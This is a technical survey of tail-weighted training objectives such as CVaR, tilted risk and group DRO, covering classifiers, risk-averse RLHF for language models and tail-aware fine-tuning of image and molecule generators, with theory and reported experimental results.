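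Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the corresponding result for DRO with f-divergences. The DRO risk rises with the error rate until the risk reaches 1, and all models with higher error rates tie. So tuning a training setting by the DRO risk of the validation errors gives the same result as tuning it by validation accuracy.

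Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this effect "criterion collapse" and extends it to many other risks. For an optimised certainty equivalent and any fixed θ, the quantity to be minimised is

θ + φ(−θ) + p × (φ(1 − θ) − φ(−θ))

Since φ never decreases, the factor multiplying p can't be negative. The expression therefore never falls as p rises, and neither does its minimum over θ. For tilted risk, φ is strictly increasing, so models with different error rates can't tie, and the models that minimize tilted risk are exactly those that minimize the error rate.

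Risks that also penalise low losses can pick a worse model than the average does. If the two-sided threshold risk is used with θ fixed at 0.9, an error's loss of 1 is closer to θ than a correct answer's loss of 0, so the model with the most errors gets the best score. Holland shows that averaging any fixed function of a 0–1 loss favours either the model with the fewest errors or the one with the most, unless the function gives losses of 0 and 1 the same value.

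### Severity has to be in the loss

A tail-weighted objective can give severe errors more weight than mild ones only if the loss function assigns them a larger loss. Suppose two systems read prescriptions. System X misreads 3% of them, and each mistake has a loss of 1. System Y misreads 2%, with a loss of 1 for mistakes on 1.9% of prescriptions and a loss of 10 for mistakes on the other 0.1%.

If the loss is 0 or 1, none of the risks in the table ranks X ahead of Y. If the loss is the cost, Y still has a slightly lower mean, at 0.029 against 0.03, but CVaR at β = 0.99 is 1 for X and 1.9 for Y. No choice of β or γ could have revealed this difference from the error counts, or from any other pass-or-fail score.

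Hu and colleagues avoid the collapse another way, by reweighting groups of cases instead of single cases. A group's average loss is its error rate, which can take any value between 0 and 1. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the classes as groups and a KL radius of 0.5. On the Adult census data, ERM had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst reweighting of the classes. DRO on single cases did no better, at 15.4% and 30.4%. DRO on groups had a higher ordinary error rate, 18.7%, but its worst-case rate was 19.1%. Group weights gave a lower worst-case rate than ERM on seven of the eight datasets, while case weights did so on two.

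Zhai and colleagues instead pick a model at random for each answer. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and no two of them fail on the same case. Half of all cases then have a 20% chance of a wrong answer and the other half have none. If a case's loss is its chance of a wrong answer, CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model. Randomising spreads the errors over more cases, which helps if the concern is that the same people always get the wrong answer. But the system still gets one answer in ten wrong, and those errors are no less harmful.

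### Cross-entropy and other surrogate losses

Developers rarely train on the 0–1 loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They use a surrogate that is easier to minimise, such as cross-entropy. The surrogate loss varies from error to error, so a tail-weighted risk can rank models differently from the mean. However, cross-entropy reflects how confident the model was and doesn't measure how much damage the mistake did.

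A single input shows what tilting does to the predictions. Suppose its label is positive with probability q = 0.9, and the model gives it a score s, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The mean cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.9. If the model can choose a separate score for every input, tilted risk is lowest when s minimises

q(1 + exp(−s))^γ + (1 − q)(1 + exp(s))^γ

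Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = log(q/(1 − q)) / (1 + γ)

The tilt divides every score by 1 + γ, so it never changes a score's sign. At γ = 1 the predicted probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and at γ = 9 it falls to 0.55. The loss on a negative label drops from 2.30 to 1.39 at γ = 1, so the tail gets lighter, but the classifier still predicts "positive" and its error rate stays the same.

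Holland proves a general version for problems with two classes. It has three conditions:

- The model can represent any function of the input (technically, any measurable one).
- The loss is a convex function of the margin, and it slopes downwards at a margin of zero. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all qualify.
- The risk is an optimised certainty equivalent whose φ is differentiable and strictly increasing.

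Any model that minimises the risk then also has the lowest possible error rate. Hu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for DRO with f-divergences.

CVaR doesn't meet the last condition, because its φ is flat below zero. Suppose every input is like the one above, with a 90% chance of a positive label. For β of 0.8 or more, CVaR is lowest at a score of zero, because any higher score raises the loss on the negative cases, which make up at least half of the tail. A score of zero favours neither label, so a model can minimise CVaR and still make far more errors than necessary. This resembles the Adult result described earlier, where direct CVaR training produced probabilities close to one half.

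The first condition matters too. Holland constructs an example in which only two classifiers are available, and they give opposite scores. With one choice of numbers, the first is right on 90% of cases, with a loss of 0.13, and wrong on the rest, with a loss of 4.02. The second is wrong on the 90%, with a loss of 2.13, and right on the rest, with a loss of 0.02. The first has the lower mean loss, at 0.52 against 1.92, but the second has the lower CVaR at β = 0.9 and the lower tilted risk at γ = 2. Minimising a tail-weighted risk can therefore select a much worse classifier than minimising the mean.

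### Tests on image classifiers

Holland trained networks from scratch on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. For each method, Holland tried ten settings and, in each of five trials, kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. For CVaR, tilted risk and the χ² risk, the ten settings included plain ERM.

The best setting for tilted risk was γ = 0, which is ERM, in every trial on every dataset. The χ² risk also reverted to ERM in every trial on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. CVaR kept some tail weight, with an average β ranging from 0.14 on CIFAR-10 to 0.46 on FashionMNIST. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all methods.

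This is good evidence that tail weighting doesn't improve average accuracy on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about the tail, because Holland selected the settings by accuracy, which is an average of 0–1 losses. A developer who selected them by the CVaR of the validation loss might have kept more tail weight. Holland also sees no conflict between these results and the gains that Li, Beirami and colleagues reported for tilting on imbalanced classes, because real models have limited flexibility and training rarely finds the exact minimum.

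A lower surrogate loss on the worst groups doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a model had to assign codes and sub-codes. Standard DRO lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.11 points on codes and 1.35 on sub-codes. A modified reweighting scheme raised both scores by 1.13 points.

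### When a network fits every training case

Large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly. If no training loss exceeds 0.001, the mean, the maximum and every risk between them are at most 0.001. Training has then nearly minimised all these objectives, even if the model does badly on some kinds of new cases.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using group DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst group. For each training case, their algorithm multiplies the weight of the case's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the group weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step multiplied by that group's weight.

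They tested it on three datasets where a misleading clue predicts the label for most cases but not for a small group:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether their hair is blond. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs, and the task is to tell whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 pairs the second sentence contains such a word and still follows from the first.

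Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard, to convergence | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
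| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in the training data. On new cases, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI, which Sagawa and colleagues describe as no improvement. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was ahead by 17 points.

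ERM and group DRO diverged when the network could no longer fit all the training data. In the image models, a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one prevented a full fit. ERM then fit the small groups poorly. Its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training data fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's better fit to the small groups carried over to new cases. The penalty didn't help BERT, for which only early stopping worked. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

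The gains look largest when ERM uses the same penalty or stopping rule, but those settings make ERM worse on small groups, so a developer using ERM wouldn't choose them. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on validation data and included a simple alternative that samples every group equally often.

| Worst-group test accuracy, % | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
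|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, equal sampling accounted for more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing and balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM, and group DRO's gain came from its adaptive weights.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

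### Why reweighting ends at the same model

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, reweighting doesn't steer training towards a better model when many models fit the training data perfectly.

A linear model has two parameters, both starting at zero, and one training case with inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. Any two parameters that add up to 2 fit the case perfectly. But every gradient step changes both parameters by the same amount, so training can only end at (1, 1). Giving the case more weight only makes the model get there faster.

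The same argument works with many training cases. Under squared loss, each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the case weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as cases, only one perfect fit can be reached from a given starting point. ERM and every reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero reach that fit. This includes CVaR, which is never below the mean loss, so if CVaR goes to zero, the mean does too.

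For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues need stronger assumptions. The network must be fully connected and extremely wide, the learning rate must be small, and each case's weight must settle at a positive value. Under squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network then become arbitrarily close as the width grows. Penalising distance from the starting parameters makes little difference unless it stops the network from fitting the data. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from ERM's by at most order √ε. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that only strong regularisation helped.

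Under logistic loss, no finite parameters bring the loss to zero, so the parameters of a linear model keep growing. Their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training case as far as possible from the decision boundary. This classifier doesn't depend on how the objective weights the training losses. For wide networks, the similar result requires a penalty and covers only inputs that the max-margin classifier classifies by a wide enough margin.

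These theorems describe where training ends if it runs long enough, so they don't rule out gains from early stopping. Zhai and colleagues reply that in benchmarks of real applications, early stopping hasn't been enough for such methods to beat ERM significantly. Very wide networks also behave almost like linear models, whereas practical networks change their internal features during training. Since the end point depends on the starting point and the data, Zhai and colleagues suggest pretraining on large datasets. They also mention surrogate losses that shrink more slowly as the margin grows, because case weights do affect the end point under these losses.

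### Pretrained networks and evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the theory about the end of training but finds that weighting the losses can still matter earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70.

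They explain this with a simplified model in which the common classes are R times larger than the rare ones. ERM takes about √R times as long to separate the rare classes from each other as to separate the common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal. Weighted and unweighted training still converge to the same outputs, so the benefit depends on stopping early enough. The analysis covers only fixed class weights, but it may also explain why early stopping helped group DRO.

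Fine-tuning of pretrained networks may normally stop well before the theoretical end point. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 and BERT on four datasets, including the three that Sagawa and colleagues used. They looked for neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of all training cases in a class converge to a single point. It didn't seem to occur within the usual number of passes through the data. When they then retrained only the last layer, it converged extremely slowly to the max-margin classifier.

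The last layer of a network often has fewer parameters than there are training cases, so it can't fit them all and reweighting can still change the result. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting in this setting and cites earlier evidence that larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones.

Pretraining alone doesn't make group DRO redundant. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 with group DRO instead of ERM raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. Fixed group weights gave slightly lower accuracy than ERM, at 46.6% and 36.4%. The group DRO results are far below the 91.4% and 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues reached in 2019 with extensive tuning. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still uses group DRO as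 a baseline, but its Waterbirds and CelebA figures are identical to Sagawa and colleagues', so they aren't an independent replication.

Results are mixed on whether group DRO beats retraining the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* found that last-layer retraining did better. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO usually did better, although two other correction methods generally gained more than either. On one synthetic dataset in that study, the model got nearly all minority cases wrong before group DRO and about half wrong afterwards, but it lost some accuracy on the majority.

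Both methods require group labels, but last-layer retraining requires them only for the held-out data. Hill and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the groups being better balanced in those data. When the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, retraining the last layer gave no improvement over ERM.

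## Tail-weighted fine-tuning of language models and other generative models

A generative model produces the text or images that determine its loss, so training changes the cases as well as their losses, whereas a classifier's training cases stay the same whatever it predicts.

Fine-tuning on a reward starts from a pretrained model. The model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a second model trained on human judgements. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. If the loss is minus the reward, the lower tail of the reward is the upper tail of the loss, and CVaR at β = 0.8 is the average loss over the worst-scoring fifth of the outputs.

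### Bad prompts and bad responses

A language model's score depends on two random things, the prompt and the response the model samples. A developer can compute CVaR over all prompt–response pairs, or compute it for each prompt and average the results.

Suppose model P has a loss of 10 on every response to 10% of prompts and a loss of 0 on every response to the other prompts. Model R has a loss of 10 on 10% of its responses to every prompt.

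| Model | Mean | CVaR over all pairs, β = 0.9 | CVaR per prompt, averaged, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: some prompts always fail | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| R: every prompt sometimes fails | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The per-prompt version protects against unusually bad responses to a prompt, but it gives a rare kind of prompt that always fails no more weight than the mean does. Its value always lies between the mean and the CVaR over all pairs, because capping the weights within each prompt is stricter than capping them across all pairs.

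Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail over prompts and responses together. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define it separately for each prompt, over the responses to that prompt. They describe the earlier method as also using a separate tail for each prompt, but its algorithm ranks responses to different prompts against each other.

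### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues change ordinary RLHF in one place:

1. Sample a batch of 128 prompts and one response to each.
2. Score the responses and keep only the lowest-scoring ones.
3. Update the model on those with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

A model that trains only on its failures has few successes to learn from, so training begins with a model already fine-tuned on positive examples and uses the whole batch for the first 30 iterations. The share of the batch used then shrinks steadily until 95% of the run is over, reaching 40% (β = 0.6) for movie reviews and 20% (β = 0.8) for Wikipedia comments. The movie-review run has 194 iterations, so only about the last ten use the final share.

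This update differs from the exact CVaR gradient, which makes every response in the tail less likely in proportion to how far its reward falls below the quantile. PPO compares each response's reward with a predicted reward, and here the prediction is based only on the kept responses. The better responses within the tail therefore become more likely, even though they are among the model's worst.

Liu and colleagues instead use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold θ for each prompt. When they trained a separate model for each risk level, this method beat the selection method in most cases. One reason may be that the two methods update the model differently.

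Their main aim, though, is a single model that takes the risk level β as an input, so that a user can choose it after training. Stating the level in the prompt gave weaker control than feeding it into the model's parameters. Their preferred version has five sets of extra parameters in the attention layers and mixes them according to the level, which adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. During training, each prompt comes with a level drawn from a list. For a level between two listed ones, they prove that the shortfall from the best possible CVaR is at most the shortfall at the listed levels plus a term proportional to the spacing between levels.

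An adjustable level can also make a model less cautious. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers limit users to a tested range in high-stakes settings, but they offer no rule for choosing β.

### Tail and average scores on new prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to continue a movie review positively, or continue a Wikipedia comment or a passage of web text without toxic language. Higher scores are better, and all the prompts are new.

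| Model and task | Prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, movie reviews | Worst | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | Worst | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, web text | Worst | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2, web text | All | 3.15 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, movie reviews | Worst | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-J, movie reviews | All | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

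The "worst" prompts are those whose own text scores badly. The figures therefore show the average response to hostile prompts and leave out terrible responses to mild ones, so they don't measure the CVaR that the training was meant to improve. The movie-review gain for GPT-2 is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The GPT-J results and the averages over all prompts come from single runs.

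The average reward also improved, possibly because the risk-averse model moved further from the original. Ordinary RLHF maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so another method can achieve a higher average reward by accepting a larger divergence. The improvement would be impossible on the training prompts if RLHF had fully maximised the average reward alone. GPT-2's perplexity on positive reviews, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from moving further from the original model, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much.

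Liu and colleagues compared models trained at different risk levels, which gives more information about the trade-off. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The harm scores below are the negative of a learned cost model's output, and the movie scores are a classifier's probability that the review is positive. The first three trained models use the selection method.

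| Trained on | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Movies, worst 20% | Movies, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model, level as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On movie reviews, training on the worst 10% more than doubled the score of the worst fifth compared with training on the worst 90%, but lowered the broader measure by 0.10. Training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary RLHF, left the worst fifth with a lower score than the untrained model did. On the harm data, the model trained on the worst 10% did better on both measures. The single model nearly matches the separately trained ones, but it uses a different input in each column, so no one setting achieves both of its movie scores.

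The movie figures are inconsistent, however. The model trained on the worst 90% scores 0.69 on its worst 60% of responses and 0.89 on its worst 80%. If both figures described the same responses, those between the 60% and 80% levels would average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, which is impossible for a probability. Perhaps each level used fresh responses. Noise could then explain the mismatch, since the standard deviations across seeds are about 0.25, but it could also explain the disadvantage of 0.10.

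### Constraining every quantile

A developer who wants both helpful and harmless answers may prefer to set a limit on harm. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. Because the limit applies to the average, many harmless answers can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with a condition on the whole cost distribution, taken over prompts and responses together.

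The condition comes from *first-order stochastic dominance*. One cost distribution is stochastically smaller than another if each of its quantiles is no higher than the same quantile of the other. Equivalently, a cost drawn from it is no more likely to exceed any given level.

If each quantile of a model's loss distribution is no higher than the same quantile for a reference model, then every law-invariant monotone risk is also no higher. Law invariance means that the risk depends only on the loss distribution, so the two models' losses can be compared quantile by quantile, and the result follows from monotonicity. These risks include the mean, VaR, tilted risk and CVaR at every β, so the developer doesn't have to choose among them.

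Many pairs of models fail this condition in both directions, so neither model's loss is stochastically smaller than the other's. For example, model A always loses 1, while model B loses 0.5 on 99% of cases and 40 on the rest. B's loss is lower than A's at most quantiles but far higher at the top ones.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore relax it. They add up the improvements over the reference model and require the total to reach a target κ:

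∫ max(0, Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u)) du ≥ κ

The total improvement doesn't subtract deteriorations. With A as the reference, B's total is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so B would pass at κ = 0.4 even though its worst loss is 40 times A's. Dominance would require the sum of all deteriorations to be zero. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity doesn't certify dominance, but say that the deteriorations typically approach zero near the end of training.

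The constraint can also weight the quantiles. A *spectral risk*, such as the mean or CVaR, is a weighted average of quantiles in which higher quantiles never get less weight than lower ones. The fall in the corresponding spectral risk equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations, so the constraint guarantees a fall of κ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. The table compares several weightings with Safe RLHF on test prompts. A positive advantage means a lower cost than Safe RLHF. The weighted column uses each row's own weights, so its values aren't comparable between rows.

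| Training method | Safe responses | Advantage in average cost | Advantage in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Exponential weights | 96% | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 |
| VaR, β = 0.9 | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |

Compared with Safe RLHF, CVaR weights produced a lighter tail but a higher average cost. Safe RLHF lowered the average cost by 138.5 relative to supervised fine-tuning, and CVaR training lowered it by about 9% less. CVaR training improved the tail by 139.8 over supervised fine-tuning, which implies that Safe RLHF had already improved it by about 83. Safe RLHF therefore achieved roughly 60% of the tail improvement while constraining only the average cost. The learned reward model rated the CVaR version's answers less helpful than those of Safe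 RLHF more often than not. With exponential weights, helpfulness was about equal.

### Choosing a tail for images and molecules

Image and molecule generators can also benefit from tail weighting, and sometimes the best tail matters more than the worst. A chemist looking for a stable molecule needs a few excellent candidates and can discard the rest. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) covers both tails for flow and diffusion models, which turn random noise into data. In its theory, the generated output is the only random quantity, and there is no separate prompt.

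For the worst 1−β of outputs, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, rewritten for a reward r, becomes

max over θ of { θ − E[(θ − r)₊]/(1−β) }

Once θ is fixed, this is an ordinary average of a modified reward, −(θ − r)₊/(1−β), which is flat above the threshold. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best model multiplies the original model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to exp(−(θ − r)₊/(λ(1−β))). Substituting this back leaves a problem with a single unknown:

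max over θ of { θ + λ log E₀[exp(−(θ − r)₊/(λ(1−β)))] }

E₀ is an average over outputs of the original model, so a developer can sample outputs from it once, solve for θ, and then run standard fine-tuning once with the modified reward. An earlier method, flow density control, needs several fine-tuning runs because the quantile moves after each one. The logarithm of a sample average is biased, as it is for tilted risk, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

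Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences between images. Every method had 82 hours of GPU time.

| Method | Average reward | Worst 20% | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.271 | −1.147 | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuning on the average | 0.852 | −0.370 | 0.306 |
| Flow density control | 0.633 | −0.604 | 0.321 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst 20% | 0.850 | −0.306 | 0.289 |

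Tail training raised the score of the worst fifth by 0.064 with almost no drop in average reward, but some diversity was lost. The gain is modest, since the reported uncertainty on each tail score is about 0.03. Fine-tuning on the average had already achieved 92% of the total improvement in the tail.

For molecules, the reward was a computed energy, and training targeted the 10% of molecules with the highest reward. Their average reward was 183.4 ± 15.8, compared with 167.1 ± 7.2 after fine-tuning on the average reward. The overall mean reward fell from 29.8 to 27.1, while the share of chemically valid molecules rose from 78.3% to 85.7%.

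The best molecule from tail training scored 5,059, while the best from average training scored 1,069. Each test run had 2,000 molecules, so its top tenth contained about 170 valid ones. If the best molecule came from one of the three test runs, it alone raised that run's result by about 30 and the mean over runs by about 10, out of tail training's lead of 16. The energy calculation is also approximate, so an extreme score could come from an error in it.

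### Matching a tail instead of shrinking it

Simulated floods should include extremes as severe as real ones. Standard generators apply a transformation of limited steepness to light-tailed noise, so their outputs have light tails too. In *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026) use CVaR to make generated extremes more realistic.

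Their loss has one term for the distance between the generated and real distributions, plus

λ × (CVaR of the real data − CVaR of the generated data)²

Both CVaRs measure how far cases lie from the origin. The penalty is zero when the two tails match and rises if the generated tail is too light or too heavy. The distance term is still needed because many distributions share the same CVaR.

The method moves the generated samples without changing the generator's parameters. If the generated tail is too light, the CVaR term pushes extreme samples outwards, with a force that follows an S-shaped curve around the quantile. If the tail is too heavy, the term pulls them inwards.

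Gamage and colleagues corrected the output of seven pretrained models on four targets, including daily river flow at 64 sites in the Ohio basin and the returns of 25 stock portfolios. The error fell in 55 of 56 comparisons. It typically fell by a factor of 14 for the whole distribution and 9.8 for the tail, so improving the tail didn't make ordinary cases worse. These reductions would show better simulation of unseen extremes only if the error was measured on data that wasn't used for the correction.

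The calculation uses no learned harm score, but the real CVaR must still be estimated from a sample. Gamage and colleagues prove that the estimate's error doesn't grow with the number of variables. For heavy tails, the error shrinks as the sample grows, at the same rate as in the bounds of Mulumudi and colleagues. On the river data, the estimated tail exponent was as low as 1.05. At that value, halving the error bound takes about two million times as much data, so the penalty's target depends largely on which floods the record contains.

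### When the score is wrong in the tail

The language and image experiments rely on learned scores, and tail weighting makes errors in those scores matter more. Suppose a harm score equals the true harm plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors cancel in the average over all responses, but the 5% of responses with the highest scores have an average score of 2.92 and an average true harm of only 1.46, so half of their average score is error. The 5% of responses with the most true harm have an average harm of 2.06, and some of them aren't in the group that training targets.

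Wrong labels cause a similar problem in ordinary training, but those labels don't change during training, whereas a generative model can learn to produce whatever the score overrates. This effect can be stronger in the tail, according to the formula from Wang and colleagues. When training targets the average, overrating an output by e multiplies its probability by exp(e/λ), before normalization. When training targets CVaR, the factor for outputs below the threshold is exp(e/(λ(1−β))), so at β = 0.8 the error counts five times as much in the exponent.

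A learned score may not measure severity. The cost model in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments learns from pairs of responses, and the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently people call one more harmful than the other. If everyone agrees that an insult is worse than a polite reply, and that bomb instructions are worse than an insult, the two gaps can be equally large. The score from the toxicity classifier that Chaudhary and colleagues used reflects the estimated probability that a text is toxic rather than how much harm it would do.

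Such scores can reward text that a reader would find incoherent. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", and the score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69.

Chaudhary and colleagues used the same classifiers for training and testing. The other groups added separate checks, which gave weaker results. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that was not used in training. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest, but the win and loss rates varied by about seven points between runs. Its clear lead in the tail of the learned cost therefore did not clearly appear in this test. A version that gives high quantiles more weight without ignoring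 low ones did better, with 30.4% wins and 20.7% losses. Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4, as the judge. On the harm data, separately trained risk-averse models beat the adjustable one in 52% to 56% of comparisons, in line with the results on the learned cost.

These checks tally wins, so a catastrophic answer counts no more than a slightly worse one. For images, Wang and colleagues report two other learned scores, but only as averages. To test the tail, Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several responses to each prompt, then averaging the worst scores. At β = 0.9, this takes at least ten responses per prompt to get one tail case.

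All five papers describe university research. Chaudhary, now at Amazon Web Services, did the work at Texas A&M University. None of the papers reports a large AI developer using these objectives to train a released model. The largest language model the researchers fine-tuned has 8 billion parameters.

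## When giving up average performance for a lighter tail is justified

Model A always loses 1, while model B loses 0.5 on 99% of cases and 40 on the other 1%, for a mean loss of 0.895. Even mild tail weighting favours A. But a developer who chooses A accepts 12% more loss on average and needs a reason for that.

### The argument from expected utility

Holland and Tanabe trace the theoretical case for averages to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who listed axioms for rational preferences between gambles. Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third possibility must not change which of them is better. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms ranks gambles by the average of some utility function. Applied to models, the argument runs:

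1. A rational developer's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. There is therefore a scale of harm on which the developer always prefers the model with the lower mean.
3. The loss function uses that scale.
4. The developer should therefore minimise the mean loss.

On such a scale, a loss of 40 is 80 times as bad as a loss of 0.5 if the developer is indifferent between a certain loss of 0.5 and a 1-in-80 chance of losing 40. The mean already accounts for severity in full, so giving the tail extra weight counts severity twice.

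The third premise is the easiest to doubt. By the theorem, a suitable scale exists, but it may not be dollars or cross-entropy. If harm grows as the loss to the power of 1.08, B's mean harm is 1.006 and A is the better model without any tail weighting.

Tilted risk with a fixed γ is compatible with the expected-utility axioms. It ranks models by the mean of exp(γL), which is equivalent to expected utility when harm grows exponentially with the loss. CVaR and the χ² risk violate the independence axiom, so no transformation of the loss makes them equivalent to expected utility.

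### The argument from repetition

Someone who doubts the axioms may still care about total harm. Over a million independent cases, A's total loss is exactly 1,000,000, while B's is about 895,000, with a standard deviation of 3,930. That is about 27 standard deviations lower, so B is almost certain to cause less total harm.

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, trading systems and nursing robots. Thoma argues that each choice should be risk-neutral from the perspective of a designer or regulator, who sets the policy for many similar choices. A single user faces far fewer choices and may reasonably be risk-averse. The probability that B does more total harm than A is 1% over one case, 39% over 50 cases and 21% over 1,000. It falls to half a percent only over about 10,000 cases.

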